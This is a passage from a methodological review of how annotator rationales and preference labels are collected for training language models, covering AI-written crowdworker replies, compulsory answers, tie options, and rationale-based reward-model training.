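| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 (all workers) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Agreement on harm (Krippendorff's alpha, all workers) | 0.111 | 0.066 |

Agreement was very low in both groups because Munir and colleagues deliberately chose posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. They consider the further drop a success because they want to record the range of people's views, not produce a consensus. It would be a failure for researchers who wanted everyone to apply the same rule.

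#### Better evidence or a prompted response?

AXLE may simply have taught workers to talk about themselves. A question invited both groups to say whether their identity or experience had affected their reading, but only the AXLE group had just spent several minutes discussing their experience. Two of the 12 AXLE workers ended all ten of their rationales with the same sentence, whatever the post was about. Five of the 12 accounts the model wrote also contained something the worker's own replies did not support.

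However, these repeated sentences do not explain the result. Without the 20 rationales that contained them and three more that copied the account almost word for word, the proportion that drew on the writer's standpoint was almost the same (48 of 97).

Munir and colleagues also argue that if workers had just guessed what the researchers wanted, their harm ratings should have become more alike. This is a fair point about the ratings but less convincing for the rationales, because each worker had a different account to reread and AXLE could have prompted each in a different direction. The drop in agreement was also uneven. Agreement fell for posts about religion and gender but rose slightly for posts about immigration, which more than half of the workers rated.

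The accounts seem to have mattered more than the extra time spent thinking. Rationales that applied a theme from the account to the post drew on the writer's standpoint 73% of the time. Those with no visible connection to the account did so 30% of the time, which was not reliably different from the 21% among workers who had no preparation.

Reminding people of an experience can also give them a reason they would not otherwise have had. Suppose that during the conversation, a worker remembers being treated as an outsider, and then rates the "hometown" post as harmful because of that memory. The rationale "I know what people mean when they say this" would be faithful. But without the conversation, the worker might have rated the post as harmless. The higher harm ratings in the AXLE group suggest that this happened to some people.

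Whether that is a problem depends on what the ratings are for. A project that wants considered judgements from people with relevant experience may benefit if they think about that experience first. AXLE could make the data less accurate if the aim is to predict how people will react when they come across such a post online. Asking some workers to rate the posts before the conversation and write their rationales after it would help separate the two effects, because any extra mention of personal experience could not then have influenced the rating.

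### Recruitment and AI-written replies

Where participants are recruited affects whether they reply at all. In *Web probing*, Behr, Meitinger and colleagues (2017) report that an average of 9% of replies were missing or unusable across 30 probes in two online surveys. The rate reached 30% when people lacked motivation and knew or cared little about the topic. They note that this seems to be less of a problem on Mechanical Turk, where people earn money for completing a task successfully. However, workers who fill in the box to get paid may not give a reason.

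Since 2022, workers have been able to generate survey replies easily with AI. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated replies in those conducted after 2022 than in earlier ones.

AI-written rationales are a particular problem because they score well on most measures of quality. They are usually clear and specific and may give several reasons, but they give no evidence of why the annotator made the choice. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that replies they suspected were AI-written were longer and more detailed than the rest. A project that judged annotators by the length of their rationales could reward those who used AI the most.

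#### How common is it?

Published figures vary enormously, partly because they count different things:

- **Submissions.** Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of them, and the rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026.
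- **Workers.** Of these 408 people, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, 68% had used it for a study at least once. In a separate survey of Prolific workers in general, 11% of those asked directly admitted to having used AI. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of Prolific respondents reported no AI use and the rest said they used it for minor changes to their language.
- **Platforms.** In a privacy survey from the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk.
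- **Researchers' experience.** Among 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated replies, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Most of them relied on signs such as writing style, so they may have missed some cases and suspected some innocent workers.
- **AI agents.** Some programs can complete a whole survey without human involvement. Sehgal and colleagues cite research that puts these at no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

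Sehgal and colleagues provide the best evidence on Prolific because they could see what workers had asked ChatGPT. Their 1% is an average over many kinds of study, and the rate could be higher for tasks that ask for a lot of writing. It also leaves out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month. But the 1% could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because regular ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average worker does.

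The figures for Mechanical Turk are less certain, because Xu and Malkin inferred AI use mainly from copying and pasting and couldn't confirm it. They compared only about 50 people on each platform, but the difference is too large to ignore. The Mechanical Turk workers who copied excerpts for McDonnell and colleagues in 2016 had no chatbots, so a replication there today might produce very different results.

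In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 5% of the Prolific workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a payment decision had been made.

Replacing the text box with a list of reasons would not prevent chatbot use either. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT answered something subjective or personal, such as a question about a preference. An annotator could ask a chatbot which response is better as easily as ask it for a reason, and then the choice would also come from the chatbot.

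#### Catching it

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. No single check caught all of them. Two agents failed a standard test for automated traffic every time, while another always passed it but was detectable because it pasted text. The agents differed from 3,242 human respondents much more in their written answers than in their ratings or response times. This is a good reason to keep at least one text box, even in a project that mainly uses lists.

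But differences between groups don't always let a researcher tell whether an individual reply was written with AI. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better. A video-based check may also help for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17% of AI agents. Such a check wouldn't catch someone who passes it and then asks ChatGPT for a rationale.

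Asking people not to use AI is easy. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked appeared to use it, compared with at most four of the 50 who were not asked, so the difference could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste does not ensure thoughtful replies, and when this was tried on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the data got worse.

A supervised room makes secret AI use much harder. The closest Xu and Malkin came to testing this was a pilot with 88 students, whom they randomly told either to use AI or not to. Online participants often browse other websites during a survey, but these students, who took part in person, did not. However, they were volunteers following instructions, so the pilot does not show how paid crowdworkers would behave in the same room. It also does not compare the reasons that students, local residents and crowdworkers give for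 the same choices.

### What supervision costs

Supervised interviews are slow and expensive. According to Meitinger and Behr, cognitive interviews typically take 60 to 90 minutes, and researchers may have to train the interviewers and transcribe the recordings. At 15 planned probes per interview, collecting 10,000 rationales would take 667 interviews, although sessions devoted entirely to probes could include more of them.

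Small samples also miss some answers. If one person in ten has a particular reason, there is about a one-in-eight chance that none of 20 interviewees will mention it. In the study of national pride, 10% of web respondents mentioned women when asked about fair treatment and 12% mentioned older or younger people, but no interviewee mentioned either group.

People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, which is why Behr and colleagues list anonymity as an advantage of web surveys. Meitinger and Behr suggest that people found it easier to admit ignorance online. Their evidence is that lack of knowledge made up 17% of the problems found online, compared with 10% in interviews. But interviewees mentioned more problems of every kind. Allowing for the number of questions each person explained, interviewees reported a lack of knowledge about 5% of the time, compared with 2% for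 web respondents.

Complaints about vague questions are better evidence of pressure. They made up 12% of the problems found in interviews but only 1% of those found online. The interviewers had encouraged people to look for flaws, and some may have criticised questions they understood well enough in order to oblige. An annotator whose supervisor has just stressed accuracy might mention accuracy for the same reason.

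### Combining supervision with a list of reasons

None of these studies varied both the setting and whether people saw possible reasons, so we have to infer the joint effect of these two factors from separate research. Hadler's experiment took place entirely online, while Lau and McHenry used an interviewer for every participant. The two studies asked about such different subjects that comparing their results would not show what effect the interviewer had.

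Offering a list of answers and supervising participants probably prevent many of the same uninterpretable replies. Hadler's lists left few such replies, and interviews without a list produced almost none. A project that already had a supervisor would therefore gain little interpretability by adding a list, and could lose some of the reasons people would have given in their own words.

Supervision's effect on faithfulness is harder to predict. A good interviewer could ask an annotator who picked "more accurate" as a reason what was inaccurate about the other response, and discover that the annotator had no error in mind. But Pew Research Center finds that people agree with statements more readily when an interviewer is present, so a supervisor who read the reasons aloud might collect even more reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

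## Should an answer or a reason be compulsory?

Interviewers get few blank replies, and a web form can get similarly few by requiring annotators to fill everything in before they move to the next page. Three different rules can do this, and each misrepresents different people.

| What the annotator must do | Whom the rule misrepresents | A way out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a response | Someone who finds both equally good | A "tie" button |
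| Give a reason | Someone who chose on a feeling they can't explain | "No particular reason" |
| Pick a reason from a list | Someone whose reason is not on the list | An "other" box |

A project can require annotators to choose between two responses, require a reason for the choice, and limit the reasons to a fixed list. It can adopt any of these rules without the others, for instance by requiring a choice but leaving the reason optional. If it adopts all three, an annotator who saw no difference between the responses still has to pick one and tick a reason such as "more accurate", and the record looks the same as one from an annotator with a real preference and a real reason.

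If a reply is compulsory, nobody can leave it blank, but some people will type nonsense or make something up, and others will quit. Optional replies avoid this but leave gaps, and the people who skip a question may differ from those who answer it.

### What an optional box costs

Even an optional text box affects how people behave. Luebker (2021) tested this in *How Much is a Box?* with 22,306 visitors to a German salary-comparison site who had just entered details of their jobs. The last question was whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person. Luebker randomly showed them no text box, a box on the same page, or a box on the next page. The box invited them to give reasons in a few keywords if they liked.

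| | No box | Box on same page | Box on next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "proceed to results without answer" | 16.6% | 42.0% | 17.5% |
| Left the survey | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Wrote a meaningful comment | | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| *Cost of each meaningful comment* | | *3.7 missing answers and 0.1 dropouts* | *0.2 dropouts* |

When the comment box was on the same page as the main question, the site lost almost four answers to that question for every comment it gained. It lost no answers to the main question when the box was on the next page, but it did lose about one visitor for every five comments. Luebker therefore recommends putting the box on a separate page.

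The layout may have exaggerated the loss of answers. The option to proceed without answering sat directly below the text box, so some visitors may have taken it as a way to skip only the box. Luebker did not test a box placed below that option. The visitors had also come for a salary comparison and had little reason to do extra work, whereas annotators are paid to finish. The 3.7 figure is therefore a poor guide to what an annotation project would lose, but the experiment is good evidence that even an optional box can reduce the number of answers.

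### Whose reasons does an optional box collect?

More than nine in ten of Luebker's visitors wrote nothing meaningful, and those who did were not a random selection. Visitors aged 55 or over had about twice the odds of commenting as those under 25. Smartphone users commented more often than computer users (9.0% compared with 5.3%). Their comments were about a third shorter but covered as many themes.

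Students may leave an optional explanation blank even when it could affect their grade. An introductory psychology course let its 416 students explain their answers on four multiple-choice tests, and the explanations could change their grades. Only 173 students (42%) did so, and they averaged less than one explanation per test. Overall, the class gained 30 points and lost five through explanations. Students still rated this format and short written answers as the two they liked most and found least frustrating. People may value the chance to explain an answer even if they seldom take it, and a student who leaves the box blank may still have a reason for the answer.

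Blanks would do little harm if they were random, but annotators with strong preferences probably have more to say and more motivation to say it. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the same two responses, and 200 have a strong preference. If half of those 200 write a reason but only 5% of the other 800 do, 100 of the 140 reasons come from annotators with a strong preference.

| | Strong preference | Weak preference | Everyone |
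|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Chose mainly for accuracy | 140 (70%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| Wrote a reason | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Wrote that accuracy was the reason | 70 | 8 | 78 (56% of reasons) |

The project would report that accuracy was the main reason for 56% of annotators, when the true figure is 30%. The tally would be wrong even if all 140 reasons were clear and faithful. Recruiting more annotators would not help, because the same kinds of people would leave the box blank.

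If the project had asked everyone how strong their preference was, it could correct the tally. Each reason from the first group would stand for two people and each reason from the second for 20, which would bring the estimate back to 30%. But the correction assumes that the 40 people with weak preferences who wrote something resemble the 760 who didn't. It also gives a lot of weight to a few replies, since one more mention of accuracy among those 40 would raise the estimate by two percentage points.

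A better solution is to ask 140 randomly chosen annotators for a reason and get one from all of them. About 28 would have strong preferences and 112 weak ones, so about 42 (30%) would name accuracy. Luebker also suggests showing the box to a random part of the sample, as Schuman did in 1966. This works only if nearly everyone in that part replies, so the project would have to press for answers.

### What happens when people have to reply?

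In *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015) surveyed 625 students at two German universities about relationships and sex, randomly assigning each student to one of three rules.

| | Free to skip | Must answer | Must answer or choose "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Admitted giving some dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
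| Average number of questions without an answer | 1.28 | 0 | 1.71 |

The differences in dropout could easily be due to chance. Décieux and colleagues still conclude that forcing answers drives people away, because 35% of the 80 students who tried to skip a question and saw an error message went on to quit. But these students had already shown reluctance by trying to skip. The fair comparison is with students who skipped a question when they were free to, and Décieux and colleagues do not report how many of those quit. Nearly all the students who quit when answers were compulsory had seen the error message, yet almost the same share of students quit when answers were optional.

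A larger experiment gives better evidence that compulsion does harm. In *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys*, Sischka, Mergener and colleagues (2017) studied 914 students, telling some at the start that they had to answer every question and the rest that they could skip any. At any given point in the survey, students who had to answer were about 1.5 times as likely to quit (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.11). Their replies to an open question averaged 54 characters, compared with 74 for the others, and 3.6% of their replies were meaningless, compared with 0.8%.

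The gap in length may partly reflect who replied, since students who answered when they were free to skip may have been keener. Only 3.6% of the compulsory replies were meaningless, although nobody checked whether the rest were true.

The evidence that compulsion increases dishonesty is weaker than the researchers suggest. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2017), in *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering*, list increased faking among the effects of compulsion in this experiment, but they found zero correlation between compulsion and admitted faking. Their conclusion relies on an indirect path, in which compulsion made people slightly more annoyed and people who were more annoyed admitted to slightly more faking. The researchers asked about annoyance and faking only after the questions, so they can't show which came first. Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2020),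 in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, report the same effects on annoyance, dropout and length, but their article apparently describes the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

Dropout can also change who remains in the sample. *Forced-response in online surveys*, a quasi-experiment at the University of Vienna, found that requiring answers substantially increased dropout and removed a difference between men's and women's dropout rates. Décieux and colleagues give its overall dropout rates as 64.1% with compulsory answers and 18.6% without. Several studies of paid survey panels in their review found no effect on dropout, perhaps because panel members want the reward for finishing.

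Paid annotators are more like panel members than like unpaid students answering questions about sex, so they will probably stay even when an answer or a reason is compulsory. The damage would appear in what they write, and a project that tracks only its completion rate may miss it.

### Milder ways to get a reply

The best-supported compromise is to prompt people politely when they skip a question, but still let them skip it. According to Décieux and colleagues' review, Al Baghal and Lynn found that an immediate prompt reduced missing answers almost to the level of face-to-face interviews, and worked much better than a reminder at the end. De Leeuw and colleagues got their highest response rates by letting people skip and then prompting them politely.

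The results for "Prefer not to answer" are more mixed. Décieux and colleagues found that respondents admitted the least dishonesty when they had this option, with fewer than two missing answers in a survey of about 100 items. De Leeuw and colleagues found that it increased missing data and often made answers less reliable. The two results are compatible if the option helps people who have no honest answer to give but also lets others skip questions they would otherwise have thought about.

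Some projects set a length instead. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, ask annotators to justify each choice in one or two sentences, typically 10 to 50 words, and to avoid vague statements. The first sentence must name the better response and say how much better it is. That takes about eight words, so an annotator could reach ten with a two-word reason such as "because clearer".

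Software can easily check the length of a reason, but a reason can meet a minimum length without explaining anything. "Discount shop retail shop" met CoS-E's four-word minimum. A minimum also penalises people whose real reason is short. "Wrong president" is a good reason for rejecting the Zuma answer, but an annotator who has to write 20 words will add something that had nothing to do with the choice.

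### Must annotators pick a winner?

A compulsory reason can be no better than the choice it explains. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that human preference datasets rarely include an option for indifference, because a verdict of "neither" seems to convey nothing useful. Annotators must therefore choose even when they have no preference. *Amulet* (2025) found that some pairs of responses in one widely used dataset were equally plausible, so the recorded winner depended on chance. It called for a "tie" label.

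The usual objection is that annotators will press "tie" to avoid thinking. This is the same problem as with "prefer not to answer", and some probably will. But annotators can also fail to prefer a response for quite different reasons, and a single button would mix them up:

- Someone comparing two equally good poems has a **tie**.
- Someone who doesn't know who is president of South Africa **can't tell** whether the Zuma or the Ramaphosa answer is right. The answers are not equally good, and another annotator could decide.
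- Someone who sees two answers that both name the wrong president may think **both are bad**.

Projects differ in which answers they accept from annotators who do not prefer either response. Annotators for *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, could choose "tie" or say that either response was slightly or much better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has no tie option of this kind but lets annotators say that neither response is valid, which it reserves for egregious failures.

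#### A model with ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has no room for a tie. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it by assuming that people cannot separate two options unless one seems better by more than some threshold. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply their model to AI responses. If $\Delta$ is the score of response A minus the score of response B, and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

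$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \tau),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{A wins}) - P(\text{B wins})$$

A threshold of zero gives the Bradley–Terry model. With a threshold of 0.69, equally good responses tie a third of the time, a realistic rate for public comparisons of chatbots.

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare A and B, and A is slightly better, with $\Delta = 0.3$. The model predicts that 403 will prefer A, 270 will prefer B and 327 will see a tie. The project's estimate of the gap depends on what it does with those 327 people.

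| Treatment of the 327 ties | For A | For B | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record them and use the model with ties | 403 | 270 | 0.30 |
| Throw them away | 403 | 270 | 0.40 |
| Force a choice, and people pick at random | 566 | 434 | 0.27 |
| Force a choice, and 80% pick B because it is longer | 468 | 532 | −0.13 |

Discarding ties makes A look better than it is. Forcing people to choose at random makes the gap look smaller, by 11% here. Liu and colleagues prove that this shrinkage has a limit (0.22 with this threshold), so the shrinkage is proportionally smaller when the responses clearly differ.

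Random choices also add noise. Counting each tie as half a win, as *Command A* does, would give A the same 56.6% that random choices give on average. But the project would need about 1,500 forced choices to estimate that percentage as precisely as 1,000 comparisons with ties would.

The last row is more worrying, and probably closer to what people do. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators break ties at random, but someone who has to choose will often look for any difference between the responses, such as length or position. If just over 70% of the tied annotators choose B, the weaker response wins. A reward model would then learn to favour length, even though these annotators did not care about it.

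Forcing a choice also hides the difference between indifference and disagreement. A result of 566 to 434 could come from 1,000 people with firm but conflicting preferences, or from a group in which 327 people had no preference. In the second case, if the project also required reasons, it would collect 327 explanations of preferences that did not exist. Many would probably be fluent and specific, and some might accurately describe the responses.

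#### Ties as training data

Developers can train on ties instead of discarding them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds the Rao–Kupper model, and a similar one by Davidson, into a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons. When a pair is marked as a tie, training pushes the two scores together instead of apart. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), replacing some decided pairs with tied ones improved a reward model, with the total number of examples unchanged. Liu and colleagues also got better results by including ties, but language models had labelled those ties, so the experiment does not show how well ties labelled by people would work.

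### What does a tie between AI responses mean?

A developer who trains on ties needs to know what people mean by them, but the findings of recent studies appear to conflict. These studies use votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and then vote for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad".

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that draws mostly reflect the prompt. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in their three datasets were draws. They had a language model rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and found that draws were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. If both models correctly name the capital of France, for example, a voter has no reason to prefer either answer. The gap between the two models' overall ratings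 made almost no difference to the likelihood of a draw.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were more common between closely matched models. Across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of one model's lead over the other was −0.575.

Both can be right. In the worked example above, increasing the gap from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a tie only from 33% to 27%. An effect that small is hard to see in single votes, where the prompt matters more, but it becomes clear after averaging hundreds of votes for each pair. A tie on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, much weaker than a high tie rate over many prompts.

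Similarity between the responses also affects how often people call a tie. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% of votes between different sizes of one generation, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Yet when people did choose between versions of the same model, their votes were more lopsided than the models' scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, mostly agreeing about a detail when they notice it and calling a tie when they don't. Forcing a choice would add guesses to those fairly consistent votes.

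A "both are bad" vote differs in meaning from a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters did not know which models they were judging. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, which suggests that people were becoming harder to satisfy as AI improved.

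Annotators who choose "tie" compare the two responses with each other, while those who choose "both are bad" compare them with their own standard, which can change over time. If that standard rose and a project stored both verdicts as ties, its tie rate would climb and the models would seem to be getting closer in quality. Annotators' reasons could drift in the same way. In 2024, an annotator might call an answer "not detailed enough" when they would have found it adequate a year earlier.

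## How do rationales and their flaws affect preference-based training?

A bad reason cannot directly harm a reward model trained only on choices, because the annotators' reasons are not in its training data. When a project does use the reasons, the harm a bad one can do depends on how the project uses them.

The hypothetical annotator in the South African example chose the Ramaphosa answer because it was long and sounded careful, then looked up the facts and wrote "Zuma resigned in 2018 and Ramaphosa took over." That reason is sensible but unfaithful. The table shows how well it would serve each of the five main uses of a rationale.

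| Use | Would this reason help? |
|---|---|
| Checking the label | Yes. A reviewer can confirm that the right answer won, though not that the annotator chose with care. |
| Finding out why annotators disagree | No. It suggests a dispute about a fact, when the real difference may be how much people like long answers. |
| Marking good and bad passages | Yes. "Jacob Zuma" is an error worth fixing, whenever the annotator noticed it. |
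| Training a model to criticise before scoring | Yes. It is a good example of checking a fact. |
| Writing explicit criteria | Partly. Accuracy is a sensible criterion, but this annotator does not apply it. |

An unfaithful reason can still help researchers learn about the responses, because anyone can check the reason against them, but it misleads researchers who want to learn about the annotator. The table is also based on the assumption that the annotator chose the better response. An annotator who picked the Zuma answer could write "it gets straight to the point", which is true of the answer, and a hurried reviewer might leave the wrong label in place.

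Invented reasons can sometimes help predict people's answers. In a pilot for *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025), 100 people answered 30 opinion questions and explained their first nine answers. GPT-4 then predicted the other 21 answers more accurately with people's own reasons than with most kinds of reasons a model had invented for them. The exception was reasons based on broad beliefs about the world, which gave results that were not significantly different from those with people's own reasons. With only 100 people, that doesn't prove the two were equally good.

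### A required reason and a delayed AI comparison

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected reasons for judgements about privacy. Each task described an AI agent that had read things like a user's emails and calendar and was about to send a message or take some other action. Workers on Prolific compared two versions of that action in four steps:

1. They marked whether each version leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. They also chose the better version and wrote a reason of at least a minimum length.
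2. Only after they submitted these answers did the page reveal an AI-written comparison. It listed the information in each version and pointed out what appeared in only one, without judging either.
3. Workers could then revise their labels, their choice and their reason.
4. A language model audited every explanation for specificity. The researchers reviewed anyone with many flagged explanations and, if they confirmed the problem, removed all of that person's work.

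There are good reasons to hold the comparison back. When Palta and colleagues showed people an AI-written argument against an answer, the answer's average plausibility rating fell in 69% of cases on one of their two sets of questions. The PrivacyAlign comparison takes no side, so it should influence people less, but it can still give them a reason they didn't have when they chose. Suppose a worker prefers one email because it sounds friendlier, then learns from the comparison that the other email mentions a medical diagnosis. If the worker rewrites the explanation to mention the diagnosis, the new explanation is more useful for checking the label but describes the original choice less accurately.

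The audit can catch a vague reason like "this one is better", but not a specific one that the worker made up or took from a chatbot.

The finished dataset has 1,350 comparisons and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Agreement was substantial on preferences (kappa 0.61), moderate on leaks (0.56) and slight on omissions (0.12). Workers had not seen the emails and other records that the agent had read, so they noticed an omission mostly when the other response included the missing information. They also marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses, and this rarity lowered the kappa.

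#### Did the reasons help?

Four AI judges agreed with one another more about leaks when they could read the human annotations, with average kappa rising from 0.47 to 0.71. However, judges who read the same annotations should agree more even if the annotations are wrong, so a better test is their agreement with labels that the researchers had carefully assigned to 60 responses. On this test, kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when a judge could read annotations of the rival response, and to 0.59 when it could also read annotations of the response it was judging.

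Tamber and colleagues then trained three small models with two kinds of reward. One came from a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. The other came from an untrained judge that was given all the annotations for the prompt, including the written reasons. The table shows the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | Reward model trained on labels | Judge reading labels and reasons |
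|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge gave better results every time, but this doesn't show that the written reasons were responsible. The judge also had the omission labels, which the researchers had left out of the reward model's training because omissions were too rare. Models trained with the reward model omitted something in 59% to 62% of their responses, compared with 49% to 52% for models trained with the judge. On leaks alone, the reward model did clearly better for one of the three models, slightly better for another and worse for the third. To isolate the effect of the written reasons, the researchers would have to give the same judge the same labels without the reasons.

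### Marking passages and rewriting them

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) combined highlights with a list of reasons. They built the list from people's own words, as Pew Research Center recommends for survey questions. Three annotators first marked passages they liked or disliked in 100 chatbot responses and explained each mark in a phrase or sentence. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one.

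Four new annotators then read pairs of long responses. They highlighted passages, ticked reasons from the list, added comments if they wished, chose the better response and briefly explained the choice. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing alone (419 seconds). Highlighting doubled the time in an earlier project on film reviews, but here annotators had to read a difficult question and two long responses even without highlighting.

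Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that wrote the response, used the annotators' marks as instructions to revise it, one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. The versions before and after each revision became a training pair, with the later one as the preferred version. A response with five disliked passages therefore produced five pairs, and no one had to compare the versions.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of the model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. They converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

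| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 |
| Two original responses, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 |
| Original, and a version with the first disliked passage rewritten | 277 | 1525 |
| Original, and a version with every disliked passage rewritten | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1,303 | 1634 |

The last method led ordinary rankings by 169 Elo points, which means it would win about 73% of the time under the usual formula. The lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. Using every step was not significantly better than using only the first and last versions, so most of the benefit came from the complete rewrite.

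The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model that rewrote its responses without marks, or one that saw the marks without the ticked reasons. Even unguided rewrites might have been better than the originals often enough to make useful training pairs.

Annotators agreed moderately about which response was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all about the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still agree with each other's marks. This is plausible, but they did not ask annotators to review one another's marks.

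For this method, an unfaithful mark is harmless if the passage really is faulty. A bigger danger is padding, where annotators mark passages they didn't mind. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones, and some may have searched for faults because the task seemed to require them. Rewriting a passage that nobody minded would teach the model to prefer a change with no value. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rewriting step may not improve the response, for instance if it leaves the style inconsistent halfway through.

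### Teaching a model to criticise before it scores

Most reward models output only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses before picking the better one, so developers can reward it for its reasons as well as its choice. To do this, they need reasons to compare the model's with, which few preference datasets include yet. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asks annotators to justify each choice, and part of Community Alignment, another public dataset, contains written explanations.

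In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the annotators' reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to run the closest available test of training with and without human rationales. A language model split each annotator's text into separate points, dropping vague or repeated ones. A second model then counted how many of these points appeared in the reward model's critique, matching each human point with at most one point in the critique.

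One prompt asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B and made four points, including that response A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred B, but it made none of these points and instead praised the emojis and clear labels. The larger o3 made three of the four points.

During training, the reward for a critique depended on how many human points it contained and how near the top of its list they were:

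$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, $I(k)$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th point matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P@k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ points that match. Suppose a person made three points and the model's first and third points match two of them. The reward is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If the same two points came third and fourth, it would be (1/3 + 2/4)/3, or 0.28. Wang and colleagues set this reward to 0 if the verdict was wrong, however well the points matched.

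They compared this method with training on verdicts alone, keeping everything else the same. The table shows accuracy on two tests of reward models.

| Test | Model | Verdicts only | Verdicts and human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Qwen3-14B | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% |

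On RM-Bench, the larger model's accuracy stayed at 93.6% for safety and fell from 95.9% to 95.5% for maths.

Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward models to train a chatbot. Training with human reasons raised the chatbot's score on creative writing from 62% to 69%. Its score on a set of hard prompts rose from 19% to 21%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

Trained on reasons alone, with no reward for the verdict, the model wrote critiques that matched the human points but then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Training on verdicts alone improved accuracy but made the critiques worse. The share of points that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. That share fell to almost zero when the reward included human reasons.

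The evidence that the model learned a general way of judging is weaker. Before training, its critiques included 25% of the points human annotators made in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. After training with human reasons, they included 37%. On creative writing judged by different annotators, the share rose only from 24% to 25%, though training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%. The model may partly have learned what one group of annotators tends to mention.

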